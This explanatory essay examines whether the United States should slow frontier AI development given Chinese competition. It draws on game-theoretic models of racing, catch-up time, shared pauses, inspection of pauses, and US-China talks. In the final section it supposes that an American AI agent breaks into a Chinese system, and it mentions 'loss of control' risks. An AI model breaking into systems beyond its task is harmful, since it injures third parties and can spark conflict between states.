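Chinese developers can stay within a year of the frontier with far fewer chips partly because they learn from American work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through both its own research and what it picks up from the leader. Let *a* be the follower's own progress per month, *G* the gap in capability, and *δ* the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

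T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months, where u = δ × G ÷ a.

Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. A follower that has been keeping pace six months behind, and makes about 80% of its progress by copying, therefore needs about 12 months to catch up. Gan takes the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project's judgement and infers the 80% from them, but nobody has measured it.

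On these figures, the United States could stop for almost a year, but only once, because the pause would use up its lead. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months using only its own research. China's shortage of chips therefore gives American regulators much of the time they have for a pause.

In the simple version of the model, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or its copying adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Export controls reduce the follower's research, while protecting model weights and research methods reduces copying. So a law that made developers guard their work better would lengthen the American lead, which is a clear exception to the claim that safety requirements help a rival.

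### When slowing down alone backfires

Some of Gan's results support the race argument. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe in his scenario is 80%. If the leader instead follows a rule that slows development just enough to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling, its chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% when the follower is left out of the calculation. But the rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up with equally dangerous models and less safety knowledge. The chance of a catastrophe from either country rises to 97%.

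This is a problem for if-then commitments, which also tend to take effect late. An early pause works much better. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and spends the time on safety research, the overall chance falls to 29%.

That figure assumes the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, for example because its AI can protect against the other's. If the follower's work remains dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%. In that case, the follower's safety work matters most. The chance would fall to 47% if the follower adopted half of what the leader had learned about safety, so a country that pauses alone has a strong reason to publish its safety research.

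### Whether rivals would keep going

China already restricts the release of AI systems in a way the American federal government does not. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. Officials use these rules largely to control political content, and models that a company does not offer to the public are exempt. The Chinese government is evidently willing to delay a release, but that is weak evidence that it would delay training. An official framework from September 2025 covers weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary.

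The argument for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It assumes that one side's choice doesn't affect the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development pays more in every round, whatever the opponent does. Over a whole game, two players who are always careful can each expect 59 points, and two who are always careless can expect 68 if no disaster occurs. Carelessness therefore leaves both better off only if the total risk of disaster is below

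1 − 59 ÷ 68 ≈ 13%.

Falling behind made players in the experiment more likely to choose unsafe options. If governments react the same way, export controls could slow Chinese developers but also make them less careful. But governments have advisers, spies and years to think, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how they would react.

### Why OpenAI halted Stargate UK

In September 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced Stargate UK, with up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulatory uncertainty, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* (2026).

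A rough calculation shows that energy could have been a serious obstacle by itself. Suppose each of the 31,000 chips, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 2 kilowatts, and British electricity costs $100 more per megawatt-hour than American. The extra cost each year would be

62 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $100 ≈ $54 million.

If the chips and their servers cost $50,000 per chip and last five years, the hardware costs $310 million a year. The difference in electricity prices would add about 17% to that.

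Regulation's role in the pause is harder to establish. Britain had no safety law for frontier models, so an existing safety requirement can't explain it. OpenAI may have worried about the promised bill, or about copyright or planning rules. It also had a reason to blame costs that ministers could reduce, since it might then return on better terms. If uncertainty about a future safety law did contribute, that is partly a reason to pass the law, because postponing it prolongs the uncertainty.

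A paused project also differs from one that has moved abroad to escape a rule. South Korea obtained its large order of Nvidia chips after passing a safety law. Developers gain little by moving if a law applies to every company that sells in the country, as the EU AI Act does and Australia's planned duties would. They can escape a halt on construction much more easily by building elsewhere, which is why the Sanders moratorium includes an export ban.

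### Whether the leader is more careful

The leading American developers publish safety frameworks and test results, and several have held models back. They are also responsible for the known break-ins of 2026. Nobody has reported anything comparable from a Chinese laboratory, but Chinese developers may have disclosed less. DeepSeek and others publish their model weights, which can't be undone, although Meta has done the same.

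Projects outside China could also take the lead if one country or company slowed down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any of these projects could succeed, the least cautious might decide the outcome for everyone. Few of them could afford a frontier training run today, so the worry is more about what cheaper computing and better methods will make possible.

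The evidence suggests that the leading American companies are somewhat more careful than their rivals, but the difference is not large or dependable. If the American government relied on this difference, it would have a reason to make it permanent by law, because each company can weaken its own safety framework when a rival is less careful.

### Why competitors cut safety

**A small lead leaves little room for caution.** Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precaution slows a team down by the same amount. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and both teams know it. To win, the runner-up must take slightly less precaution than s − Δ. It values its own safe victory at 1 and the leader's at 1 − e, where *e* measures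 the enmity between them. It will cut its precautions and overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or in other words if s > Δ ÷ e.

The leader can therefore take precautions of only Δ ÷ e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, which means the runner-up thinks the leader's victory is as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity would cut that chance to 40%, as would doubling the lead. Talks that make rivals less afraid of each other could therefore improve safety even if they don't produce a limit on AI.

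**Dearer compute may or may not help.** In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Let *β* and *α* measure how strongly performance and safety respond to compute, and let *θ* measure how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If a developer halves its spending on both, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

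(1 ÷ 2)<sup>α − θβ</sup>.

Raising the price of compute makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. With α and β both at 0.5, for example, the odds improve by a factor of 1.4 if θ is 2, but fall to 0.84 of their former level if θ is 0.5. A construction halt would make compute more expensive, so it would improve safety in this way only if safety gets much harder as models improve.

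Jensen and colleagues also find that a very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can afford to spend on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse by encouraging the developer to compete harder. Governments that give modest grants for computing are closer to the second case, unless they attach safety conditions.

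**Firms can sometimes hold back without a government.** Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that speed. If either firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits may strike at rate *λ*. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest version, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

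- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, they can hold back together, and constant racing is no longer stable.
- In between, either outcome is stable.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms would cooperate at much lower levels of danger. Between the thresholds, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

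Secrecy makes restraint harder because, if firms see each other's models only after release, a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Requiring developers to disclose their internal models could help them restrain one another. The modelled firms consider only the profits they themselves would lose in a disaster, so a government would want to hold back in some cases where the firms would race.

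**One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.** *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. If they race, development takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, the same as in the paper's single-laboratory scenario. A common limit on research, set to maximise their joint profits, would lengthen development to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, the other two reduce research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction from the common limit.

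Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at 50%, so the model isn't evidence that real companies compete this hard. It does show why Anthropic's pause and a national law are such different measures. A law that also covers OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI removes most of a company's reason to fear going first, leaving only foreign rivals to worry about.

### Proposals to slow down together

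In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of frontier AI. These tools would make it possible to slow down later, whereas the 2023 letter had asked laboratories to stop at once. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the 2026 letter, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

In September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, the only one it could carry out alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported slowing down.

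Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can delay one release, but not that it would keep delaying if that meant losing the lead.

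Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. This is a fair concern about any agreement among competitors to do less. American competition law might forbid such an agreement, so the companies would probably need the government's permission to coordinate their pace. A law that set the pace would avoid that problem and would also stop Meta from staying out.

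### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Suppose the United States and China both stop trying to make their models more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Neither gains on the other. But a country that secretly resumes research will have more compute with every month that passes, so it will need less time to catch up. In the scenario of Gan's paper on agreements, where compute doubles every six months, the follower's catch-up time shrinks like this:

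| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up in secret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own research within that time. If inspections would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that a cheat escapes for *w* months is e<sup>−mw</sup>. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as

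m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1)] ≈ 0.383.

A shorter catch-up time therefore requires more frequent inspections. Inspections at a monthly rate of m reduce each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, inspections prevent cheating only if the catch-up time is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or roughly 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and from then on the inspections needed to prevent cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

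Halving the cost of inspections would extend the limit to 31.8 months. If a country needed two months to restart its research, the limit would be only 10.9 months. Requiring both countries to do equal amounts of safety research, and checking that they do, would extend the limit to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. He also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive even if the lead is temporary. But in his scenario, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still finishes first. If governments cared only about who finishes first, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

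The general point depends less on those numbers. The time to respond shrinks because both countries keep building. A pause that also froze the number of chips would remove that cause, and inspectors can count chips and buildings more easily than they can judge what a training run is for. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause from 2035 includes chip counts and data centre audits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that can report on their own use, which might also help inspectors if an international body oversaw the chips' production.

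### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

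On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. They would do this when Trump and Xi next met, in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

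An alert channel would be useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese system, or the reverse, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Shared testing methods could help each country judge the other's safety claims. But none of the aims Bessent listed would limit training or let either country count the other's chips, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
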